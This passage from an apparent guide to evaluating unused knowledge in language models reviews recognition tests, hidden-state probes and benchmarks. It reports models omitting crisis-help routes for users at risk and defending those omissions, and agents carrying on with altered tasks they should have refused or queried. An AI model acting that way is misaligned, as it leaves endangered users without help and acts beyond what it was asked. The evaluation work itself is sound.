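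Most of the rest came from related facts that the model recalled while thinking. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain from thinking, measured by whether at least one of many sampled answers was right. Recalling facts can also mislead a model. When its thinking contained an invented fact, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

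An evaluator should therefore let the model think before recording a fact as missing, but check how it reached its answer. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the club where Oasis first played. A model could recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a club there, was hosting new bands at the time, and then make a good guess. A date or an unusual surname is much harder to guess this way.

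### Recognition and the problem of guessing

*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families could recognise words they failed to produce, as people often can. The test used 2,406 pairs of a definition and a word, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, with the definitions reworded so that none matched a dictionary entry. For each definition, a model gave its most probable answer and 20 randomly sampled ones. Depending on the model, none of these 21 answers was acceptable for 15 to 29 percent of the English words and 57 to 72 percent of the Chinese ones.

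The researchers then showed the definition with four options, in four orders that put the right word in each position once. A model recognised a word if it chose it in at least three orders. Among the words that models couldn't produce, those they recognised outnumbered those they didn't by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. (The ratios exclude words that a model chose in exactly two orders.)

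Changing the order of the options gives less protection against guessing when a model nearly always chooses the same word whatever the order, as these models did. To pass, a model had to choose the right word in three or more orders. A model with no knowledge would pass about 5 percent of the time if it guessed afresh for each order, but about 24 percent of the time if it kept choosing the same word. The actual pass rates were 89 percent in English and 78 percent in Chinese, so blind guessing explains little of the result.

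Elimination is harder to rule out, since a model can choose the option that best fits a definition without having known the word before. To measure this, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy, a real word that fits the definition fairly well but isn't a correct answer. Four of the models consistently chose the decoy in 28 to 41 percent of cases. With the right word restored, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. This difference measures recognition better than the raw pass rate does, but it probably still overstates recognition, because the decoy fits the definition less well than the right word.

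Recognition went up when Xia and colleagues used 500 rarer words, such as "muntjac", because the wrong options tended to come from distant subjects and were easy to reject. Wrong options with closely overlapping definitions made the test harder and lowered the two ratios to 5.7 and 3.2. WikiProfile's reverse question about Love and Money has a similar weakness, because one of the options is Friends Again, a band mentioned in the question.

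### The first-letter test

To avoid using options, Xia and colleagues gave the models the first letter of the missing word, or its first character in Chinese. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, was asked to name the belief that countries should run their foreign affairs without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, yet chose "unilateralism" from the four options in every order. When the prompt added that the word began with "u", it wrote "unilateralism" in 20 of 20 samples. It wrote the word in none of 20 samples when the prompt was unchanged, and in none of 20 when the prompt gave a wrong letter.

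Few cases were as clean as this. The table shows how often models produced the right word at least once after failing 21 times.

| Condition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retry | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct letter added 50 points over the matched retry in English, and the correct character added 30 in Chinese. Using the wrong letter as the baseline makes the gain look larger than it is, because a model that follows the wrong letter can't give the right word.

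Some failures might have come from definitions that fit several words, in which case the letter would only have shown which word the researchers wanted. Three annotators checked the English items and confirmed that only 330 of the 640 had a single right answer. On those 330, the gain was still 50.5 points.

Given the correct letter, models also produced 49 percent of the English words they had failed to recognise among the four options, compared with 63 percent of those they had recognised. The first figure comes from only 159 failures, but it is high enough to show that failing a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that a model has not stored the word.

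### Retrieval or a narrower search

The first letter is part of the answer, so a model might use it to build a word that it never linked with the definition. To test this, Xia and colleagues wrote definitions for invented words and supplied their first letters. Models produced the invented word in 0 of 1,600 English cases and 1 of 1,596 Chinese ones, so the letter doesn't let them build an arbitrary word. But the prompt asked for a real word, so a model that searched its vocabulary for words fitting the definition and the letter would also have failed to produce the invented ones.

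The researchers next supplied the first letter of a decoy. Models sometimes produced the decoy, so a first letter and a rough fit to the definition can be enough to elicit a word. They produced the right word 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese. But the decoys generally fit the definitions less well, so a search for words matching the letter and definition would also favour the right word.

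Comparing only right words and decoys that fit equally well is more informative. In English, models produced the right word in 62 percent of cases and the decoy in 33 percent, which suggests that the definition and the word are linked by more than fit. The difference is based on 44 definitions and has a 95 percent interval of 8 to 48 points. In Chinese there was no clear difference.

Xia and colleagues therefore leave open whether the letter helps a model retrieve a link it had already stored between the word and its meaning, or only narrows the candidates enough for the model to work out the match. Either way, the weights hold the word and something about its meaning, so the model doesn't fail simply because the word is missing.

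The test also seems to depend on the material. On 300 items covering capitals, chemical elements and two-digit multiplications, giving the correct first letter or digit rescued only 2.0 percent of the failures that models had recognised, and giving a wrong one rescued 1.3 percent. A first digit is little help with a multiplication. For factual questions, Sok and colleagues supplied the whole first token instead of a letter, and compared it with wrong first tokens matched for answer type and prior probability.

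Asking the model whether it knows the word can't replace these tests. Xia and colleagues let models report that a word was on the tip of their tongue, and the models did so about as often for words they couldn't recognise as for words they could.

### Why a learned fact may stay out of reach

Nobody can be sure which facts an ordinary model learned from its training data. Researchers can teach a model a new fact by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, and then see where the model fails to use that fact.

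In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Pythia 410M, on the same 1,000 facts about the capitals of fictional countries. For one copy, they wrote the facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." For the other, they wrote the facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

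Both copies completed the new statements almost perfectly, at 99.5 and 99.7 percent. When the request looked like an item in a list, "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements scored 0 percent and the other scored 97.7 percent. Since both copies had the same training on the new facts, the difference must come from what the other copy had learned earlier about answering requests. Making the second stage four times as long left the statement-only copy at zero.

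The earlier facts didn't have to be true. Training on request forms with the wrong capitals raised later success on the list form to 64 percent, and training on currencies raised it to 90 percent. The earlier training transferred a way of responding to a form of request. The last few words of the request mattered most. In a run that taught five kinds of fact together, changing the end of the list request from a colon to "is" raised the statement-only copy's success on capitals from 0.2 to 81.4 percent. Replacing the model's internal state just before the answer with the state from a successful request had a similar effect, which confirms that the facts were in the weights.

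These results come from small models and artificial facts, and larger models have seen many more forms of request. Qwen2.5 1.5B already scored 60 percent on the list form after training only on statements. Even so, someone who has fine-tuned a model on a company manual should first test it with prompts in the manual's own wording. If the model answers those correctly but fails on users' questions, training on a varied set of questions is likely to help more than repeating the manual.

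A model may also recall a new fact but fail to combine it with another. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six models pairs of facts from biomedical and academic databases, such as which gene is active in the embryo and which drug targets that gene. The models correctly answered between 97 and almost 100 percent of questions about single facts, but only 5 to 18 percent of questions that required both, such as which drug targets the gene active in the embryo.

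Dai and colleagues propose that the network, which processes text in a series of layers, works out the answer to the first step in the wrong layers. They found useful information about a new fact in the early and late layers, but the network seemed to combine facts in the middle ones. Copying the model's own representation of the starting item, here the embryo, to a better layer multiplied success on the combined questions by 2.2 to 6.2. These gains are an upper limit because they come from the layers that worked best, but copying a representation from an unrelated fact helped much less.

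A prompt to reason step by step also helped and is much easier to try. It raised Qwen2.5 7B from 12 to 39 percent on the combined questions, compared with 50 percent for the copying. An evaluator who finds that a model has stored two facts but can't connect them should try this prompt before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

Fine-tuning can also make old facts harder to produce. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), it lowered a model's score on open trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8 percent but barely changed its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. The first token of the right answer was also at the top of the model's ranking about as often as before. Some of the lost points may therefore come from later tokens or a changed style of answering, since the scoring required an exact match.

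*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact depends on different weights in different tasks, so the weights may not hold a fact in one place that every task can use. If so, evaluators who find that a model has stored a fact should report which task showed it, because a model that can use the fact to complete a passage may not be able to use it to plan a menu.

Training may make a model reliable on facts it rarely gets right. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes rewarding a model for its own occasional correct answers. The model then reliably recalled facts it had seldom produced, though the training taught it nothing new. The method can't recover a fact that never appears in the samples, even if the model has stored it, because there is no correct answer to reward.

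## Look for unused knowledge in the model's internal states

An evaluator with access to the weights can look for a fact in the model's hidden states as well as in its output. Hidden states are the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from those numbers. If a probe finds the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, the model may have knowledge that it doesn't use. But the probe may have learned the answer from its training labels or from clues in the visible text.

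### How a probe works

After each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token in each. To train a probe, an evaluator gives the model many inputs with known labels, such as menus that a pharmacist has marked safe or unsafe for a patient on warfarin, and records the numbers h at one layer. The most common probe is a logistic regression:

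p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w · h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p fits the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. The evaluator then tests the probe on new menus.

Even a probe this simple can learn information the model hasn't stored. Suppose the model represents spinach and kale as leafy greens but has stored nothing that links them to warfarin. The probe would learn from the pharmacist's labels that menus with leafy greens are unsafe. It would then score well on new menus, even though only the probe had learned the link to warfarin.

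Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also called AUC). AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen unsafe menu a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between safe and unsafe, whereas a model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" has already applied one. To show that a probe beats the model's answers, an evaluator has to score both with the same measure on the same items.

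### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, met this requirement by defining knowledge as a ranking. For each question they collect correct and wrong candidate answers, score them all, and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

The scores can be external (computed from the model's output probabilities) or internal (computed from its hidden states). A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

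One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs to rank. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent, and its probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. The researchers also showed the model each candidate and measured the probability that it would call the candidate correct. Those probabilities ranked five pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

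The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The candidate answers came from 1,000 samples per question. The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with a wrong answer sampled from the same model. If the training set had also included questions the model got wrong, the probe might only have learned to recognise easy questions.

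The probe's K was higher than that of the best external score for every model and question type. The gap averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama 3 8B to 57 percent for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a 40 percent gap could mean a K of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

The probe ranked some correct answers highly although the model almost never wrote them. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64 percent of questions, so the researchers added it to the candidates. On 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct. An answer that does not appear in 1,000 independent samples likely has a probability below 0.3 percent, so finding it by sampling more would take a lot of compute.

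I would want one more control before accepting the 9 percent. The added answer is the only candidate that didn't come from the model's samples, and the probe might rank it first for a reason unrelated to its being correct, such as being a cleanly written name. An evaluator could add a wrong name of the same type, for example the author of a different book, and count how often the probe ranks that first.

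Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have been 32.0 percent with the reference answer added to the samples, but in practice users don't have that answer.

### Two probes on multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to choose from the given options. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two probes on the hidden state just before the model chooses an option. The knowledge probe learned to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learned to predict the option the model would choose.

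They then tried to make the two match while the model was running. The basic version of their method makes the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the prediction probe's scores for the options equal to the knowledge probe's. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, with the change applied at six layers.

| Test | Model | Knowledge probe | Model after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
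| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 56.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 59.9 | 89.1 | 76.8 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics, with options) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| MMLU STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 54.7 | 54.9 | little change |

Park and colleagues conclude that many failures come from how models use knowledge rather than from missing knowledge. But the probe did hardly any better than the model on tests of ordinary factual knowledge. It did much better on tests where it helps to know what kind of answer counts as correct. On about half of the BBQ questions, for example, the right option is "undetermined", because the text doesn't give enough information to answer. Llama chose that option 13 to 27 percent of the time, and the probe chose it 38 to 51 percent of the time. The probe could have learned from its labels that "undetermined" is often right.

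The alignment's success doesn't rule this out, because alignment passes whatever the knowledge probe learned on to the model. A fairer comparison would give the model the same advantage, either by telling it to choose "undetermined" when the text leaves the question open or by putting some of the labelled examples in its prompt.

If the probes had found general knowledge, the correction should also have worked on other tests. It did in a few cases, mostly between similar tests, but in many others it helped little. Alignment raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy only from 41.7 to 44.2 percent when the model answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, and lowered it from 91.6 to 90.7 percent on GSM8k.

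### A probe for clinical hazards

A much larger gap appears in a study of medical triage, which requires spotting messages about patients who need urgent attention. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. The model's answers caught 65 of the hazards, or 45.1 percent, while a probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1 from 98.2 and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its answers.

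The two figures can't be subtracted because they measure different things. The 45.1 percent is sensitivity, the share of hazards caught, which doesn't account for false alarms. A model that called every message hazardous would have a sensitivity of 100 percent and an AUROC of 50 percent. Qwen correctly cleared 84.4 percent of the benign cases. For yes-or-no answers, with ties counted as half, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and the share of benign cases cleared, which here is about 65 percent. Accuracy can also be compared directly, and Qwen's answers were right in 70 percent of cases while the probe was right in 96 percent.

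Part of the remaining gap came from grading errors. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, sensitivity rose to 72.9 percent, so 40 of the 79 supposed misses were probably hazards the model had flagged in other words.

The probe's score is also weaker evidence of medical knowledge than it appears. The probe already had an AUROC of 96.4 percent at the first layer. The researchers averaged the hidden states over all the words of a message, so at that depth the probe's input was little more than a record of which words the message contained. The source of a message was also a clue to whether it was hazardous. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A rule that called every physician-written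 case hazardous and every real message benign would be right 80 percent of the time and have an AUROC of about 83 percent, without any medical knowledge. Testing the probe separately on the two sources would show how much its score depended on this difference.

Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the answers by changing the model's internal states.

| Method | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
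|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B, a medical model with labelled internal concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| The same with random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Amplifying features associated with hazards in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Moving Qwen's state at layer 22 towards its state on detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same at layer 23, with a stronger push | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

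The first method did no better than changing concepts at random. The last method did best, but left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random push at the same strength. At half that strength, a random push corrected 3 misses but turned 9 detections into misses, so the chosen direction probably has some effect. The counts cover only the hazards, so they don't show how many benign messages the push turned into false alarms.

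These results don't establish that the model knew about the hazards and failed to act. If about half of the misses were grading errors, the model had nothing to correct in those cases, and some "corrections" may only have changed the wording. For the real misses, the probe may have detected information that the model doesn't use when it answers, or learned to recognise hazards from the labels it was trained on.

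### When the answer is already in the output or the text

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, built a test that makes such alternatives easier to separate. They gave small models premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The models could answer only YES or NO, so a probe couldn't pick up clues from the length or style of a reply.

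Qwen3 0.6B answered YES every time and so scored 50 percent. A probe of its internal states had an AUROC of 0.964 on kinds of argument the probe hadn't trained on. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because the margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO, had an AUROC of 0.887 and takes no training to compute.

Most of the information had therefore reached the output, but the cut-off between YES and NO was in the wrong place. Suppose the margin is 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one. The model answers YES to both because both margins are above zero, but subtracting 3 from each gives the right answers. Fitting one such number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent on arguments not used in the fitting. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, so an evaluator could have discovered most of this ability without the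 hidden states. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.08 for this model and 0.008 for Qwen3 8B.

Some of the probe's score came from the wording of the conclusions. The probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, which made it impossible to check whether a conclusion followed. Negated sentences often sounded implausible on their own. On invalid conclusions that kept the same words but swapped the roles of people or things, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. This is better evidence that the model had compared the conclusions with the premises.

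Most earlier studies let the model write freely and then trained a probe to predict whether its answer was right. Villuri and colleagues did the same, but also compared the probe with ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With correctness labels from keyword matching, the features scored 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With more careful labels, the features scored 12 to 13 points higher than the probe for the 4-billion-parameter model. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be detected without examining their internal states.

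A good method should also find no knowledge when the model has none. The researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. Every false position was the true end of another path, so the position alone didn't reveal the answer. On paths of four to six moves, which the model apparently couldn't follow, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to guessing. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the probe found information that the output mostly lacked.

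These tests used artificial tasks and models of at most 8 billion weights, so they don't refute every claim of hidden knowledge. A misplaced cut-off can't explain the *Inside-Out* result, because K only compares answers to the same question. But that study trained its probe on 2,000 labelled questions, while its external scores used no training. Training a classifier on the plain text of the same questions and answers would show how much can be learned from the labels alone.

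### How much a probe adds

A probe of hidden states can predict errors well but add almost nothing to a prediction made without them. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this on cybersecurity questions. They trained a predictor on everything available without hidden states, including the prompt, the answer, its probabilities and its agreement with other samples. Adding the hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. On the open-ended task, Qwen's errors could be predicted with an AUROC of 0.983 using only the identifier it wrote, so the hidden states had little to add.

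*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found a similar overlap when using a probe to predict how badly a model would do on the next token. Controlling for the model's confidence in its output and the overall size of its activations removed an average of 60 percent of the probe's signal across 14 models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 points better than features of the prompt. The paper points out that a model has to represent its decision to refuse a question but doesn't have to represent whether its answer is true.

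Some probes pass a strict comparison. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that read what a request requires of a model, such as which source of information it needs. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 points. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on hidden states often estimated less common economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did. This held even when the linear models were trained without labels for the statistic being estimated, so the labels can't simply have supplied the values. However, the linear models may have inferred a region's statistic from other information about the region in the hidden states, rather than finding the figure in the weights.

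### Controls for a probe result

An evaluator who reports hidden knowledge should show the results of these checks.

| Control | Sign that the claim is too strong |
|---|---|
| Test on facts, question types and sources that the probe didn't train on, and choose the layer without using the test set | The score falls sharply |
| Train a classifier on the visible text, including length and format | It matches the probe |
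| Run the probe on the first layer, and train it on shuffled labels | The first layer does nearly as well, or shuffled labels score above chance |
| Remove the information needed to answer | The probe still does well |
| Score the output probabilities, with a fitted cut-off where the answer is yes or no | They close most of the gap |
| Train a probe on another model's hidden states | It predicts the first model's errors equally well |
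| Include items the model cannot know or work out | The probe "finds" answers to them |
| Change the hidden state in the probe's direction and in a random one | Both rescue and harm similar numbers of items |

The comparison with another model, which *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses, shows whether the probe detects something particular to one model or only how hard a question is. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports several of the other checks well. Its probes distinguished questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95. AUROC was about 0.5 with the first layer or shuffled labels, at most 0.58 with question length, and at most 0.60 with the subject's popularity. However, such a probe shows only that the model's states differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions, not that they contain the answers to questions the model gets wrong.

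Failing to find an answer with a probe is weak evidence that the model lacks it, since the information may be in a form that a linear probe can't read or at a token the evaluator didn't record. If the probe does find the answer, the evaluator still needs a test suited to the specific claim about what the model knows. For the warfarin menus, the evaluator could again swap warfarin for a drug without the interaction, this time keeping the menu fixed. A probe that only detects leafy greens would classify the menu as unsafe with either drug.

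## Compare what the model recognises with what it does

An evaluator without access to the weights can also look for unused knowledge by showing the model a right response beside a wrong one, asking it to choose, and then checking whether it gives the right response unprompted. For the dietitian's model, the choice could be between a menu with steady portions of greens and one that puts them all on the weekend. Unlike the four-option test of word recognition, this tests behaviour, so a model that chooses well and then acts differently hasn't necessarily forgotten anything.

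### What Mary knows and what Mary will do

An early version of this test came from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two options, so guessing scores 50 percent.

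GPT-5 was right about awareness in 98.5 percent of the stories, about behaviour in 64.4 percent and about reasonableness in 40.0 percent. GPT-4o scored 15.3 percent on reasonableness, far too low to come from guessing. It apparently treated paying for mouldy crisps as unreasonable even when the buyer couldn't have known about the mould.

Gu and colleagues then repeated the awareness question and the model's own answer in the prompt. This reminder added nothing that the model hadn't already produced, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0 to 96.9 percent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 percent on reasonableness. Telling the same model to think step by step raised the two scores only to 77.2 and 39.4 percent.

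*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) repeated the test on three open models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4 percent on awareness and 28.9 percent on behaviour, which rose to 63.2 percent with the reminder. Putting a solved question from the same family of scenarios in the prompt raised behaviour to 66.0 percent but lowered reasonableness from 26.2 to 14.0 percent, a drop that the average alone would have hidden.

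The near-perfect awareness scores are weaker evidence than they look, because everyone in these stories is unaware of the problem and the right answer to the awareness question is always no. In Gu and colleagues' results, Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8 percent on awareness, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1 percent. This pattern is better explained by a tendency to answer no than by an understanding of what Mary knows. Stories in which Mary has already opened the can would reveal that tendency.

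A study of flawed science questions has the same weakness. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 questions with false premises, contradictions or missing information. GPT-4 pointed out the flaw in 34.9 percent of them when asked only to answer, 48.6 percent when the prompt mentioned possible issues, and 88.1 percent when asked directly whether the question had an issue. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 10.8, 40.1 and 95.0 percent. A model that found fault with every question would have scored 100 percent, so the direct test needs sound questions too.

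Some of those failures are also debatable. One question wrongly states that quenching a metal is the same as tempering it, then asks how enthalpy applies to metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy and ignored the false statement. That answer might satisfy a student who wanted to learn about enthalpy. In about a quarter of the 646 GPT-4 failures that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, the model similarly answered the part it could.

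### Recognising a crisis and pointing to help

Whether an omission counts as a failure matters much more when the user is in danger. For *DistressBench* (October 2026), Rein, Oathout and colleagues had licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians also specified what a good reply should do in each conversation, by rewriting and adding to a model's drafts. They produced 6,901 criteria, each weighted by its importance in that conversation. One criterion might require the reply to acknowledge the person's pain, and another to mention the 988 crisis line. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether the last reply in the conversation met each criterion.

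The researchers ran 25 models on the full set three times. In 36,337 conversations, the reply met every criterion for recognising the crisis, but in 12,824 of those (35.3 percent) it missed at least one criterion for directing the person to help. The rate was 15.9 percent for the best-scoring model and 69.6 percent for the worst. On a smaller set of replies, the overall rate was 38.0 percent using clinicians' labels and 38.6 percent using the judge models' labels, so the gap wasn't caused by using models as judges.

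A conversation can miss one criterion and still offer help, so the researchers coded what help was offered in a random sample of 200 of these conversations. A language model did the first round of coding, and one researcher checked 20 of the conversations without seeing the model's codes.

| What the conversation offered | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help | 94.5% |
| A crisis line or emergency service | 77.0% |
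| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

Most omissions were therefore incomplete or generic advice. If the conversations that met every resource criterion all offered adequate help, about 3 in every 100 recognised crises got no adequate route to help and 2 in 100 got no route at all. Those failures are still serious, but the 35.3 percent figure overstates how often they happened. The scoring rule also added to the omissions because it counted only the last reply. In 25 of the 120 conversations with several turns, the model had offered a route earlier and didn't repeat it at the end.

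### A blind choice, then a stated criterion

These results show that what models recognise in their replies can differ from what they do there, but not whether a model that left out the crisis line could tell that a reply including it was better. Rein and colleagues tested this on 22 of the models with 120 of the conversations.

1. They found a criterion that the model's reply had failed and the clinician's reply had met, according to all three judges.
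2. They showed the model both replies in random order, without the criterion, and asked which was the better message to send and what it did differently.
3. They showed the same pair with the criterion and asked which reply met it.

The researchers then added up the weights of the failed criteria and split the total by outcome. The results cover 21 models and 3,687 failed criteria, and exclude one other model because it often failed to choose the clinician's reply even over a deliberately bad one.

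| What the model did | Share of lost weight |
|---|---|
| Chose the clinician's reply and named what its own had left out | 7.1% |
| Chose the clinician's reply without naming the omission | 3.9% |
| Chose its own reply, but identified the clinician's as the one that met the criterion | 85.0% |
| Could not identify the reply that met the criterion | 4.1% |

Only 11 percent of the lost weight fits the usual idea of unused knowledge, in which the model can pick the better reply but wrote the worse one. Inability to tell the replies apart accounts for 4.1 percent. Because a model that can't tell them apart would still guess right about half the time, the real share may be nearer 8 percent, which is still small.

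### When the model applies a different standard

The 85.0 percent suggests a third possibility besides missing and unused knowledge, which is that the model understands what the evaluator wants but applies a different standard for a good reply. When models explained their choices, they explicitly defended the omission in 39.4 percent of cases involving resources, 33.6 percent of those involving steps to calm the person, and only 5.3 percent of those involving compassion. A model might, for example, explain that a hotline number would feel dismissive to someone who had only mentioned feeling low.

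This case needs a different fix. Teaching the model about crisis lines would add nothing, and a vague reminder to be careful might not change which replies it treats as careful. The developer has to decide that the standard is right, then state it in the instructions or train the model to follow it. Rein and colleagues leave the choice of standard to clinicians, but three clinicians gave the same verdict on only 75.1 percent of the recognition criteria, partly because the guidelines were unclear about whether a reply had to name the distress or could simply respond to it.

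The 85.0 percent is an upper limit on disagreement about the criteria, because the model chose between whole messages. It could have agreed that the crisis line belonged in the reply and still chosen its own message for its tone. When the researchers replaced the clinician's reply with another model's reply that met the same criterion, models chose the alternative 34.0 percent of the time, up from 10.4 percent. Part of the original result therefore came from how the clinicians' replies were written.

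Models also chose the clinician's reply more often when it was longer relative to their own, from 5.3 percent of cases when it was relatively shortest to 15.8 percent when it was longest. But when the two replies were within 20 percent of each other in length, models still chose their own 92.8 percent of the time, so length explains only a little of their preference for their own replies.

Length is a bigger problem for the benchmark's ranking, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. The top model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and fell to seventh place after an adjustment for length. The adjustment may be too large, since a safety plan takes words to write. The 35.3 percent figure depends much less on length. The rate was 36.5 percent for the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7 percent for the longest.

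Rein and colleagues also warn that a choice between finished replies doesn't show why the model wrote the one it did. In 300 conversations where a model had chosen the clinician's reply and named the omission, they gave the model its own explanation and asked for a new reply. The new reply met the previously failed criterion only 53.2 percent of the time. A model that can name what is missing evidently can't always supply it in a form that satisfies the judges.

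Two further conditions would make the diagnosis firmer. The evaluator could add only the missing element to the model's own reply, keeping the style the same, and ask the model to choose between the two versions. The evaluator could also state the criterion before the model writes anything, which the follow-up didn't do. If the model then met the criterion, that would show it can follow the clinicians' standard, even if it applies a different one by default.

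### Count failures where the model has shown the capability

To measure how often a model fails to use a capability, an evaluator should count only the items on which the model has shown that capability. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that need to know when to stop. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask a question. For example, an instruction to send a patient's record might no longer specify which patient.

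Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. The conditioned abstention rate leaves out the pairs in which it couldn't do the ordinary task:

conditioned abstention rate = pairs with both versions right / pairs with the ordinary version right

| Model | Ordinary version right | Both versions right | Conditioned abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
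| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 59.4% | 77.6% |

Gemini and Claude tie on paired accuracy for different reasons. On tasks each could do, Gemini failed to stop properly about 34 percent of the time and Claude about 22 percent, compared with a median of 41 percent for all 17 models.

The evaluator should report all three columns because the conditioned rate can mislead on its own. An agent that went ahead with a random 10 percent of tasks and refused the rest would have a conditioned rate of 90 percent but a paired accuracy of only 9 percent.

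Completing the ordinary task also doesn't show that the agent can spot the problem in the altered one. Some problems appeared only in a tool's output, and in 74 percent of failures on those tasks, the agent received that output and carried on. It may have overlooked the problem, or noticed it and judged it too minor to stop for. Asking the agent directly whether each version of the task has a problem would help to separate these explanations.

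Liu and colleagues separate the ability to tell the versions apart from the willingness to stop with two measures from signal detection theory. Let h be the share of altered tasks on which the agent says it is stopping, and f the share of ordinary tasks on which it says so. Then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −(z(h) + z(f)) / 2

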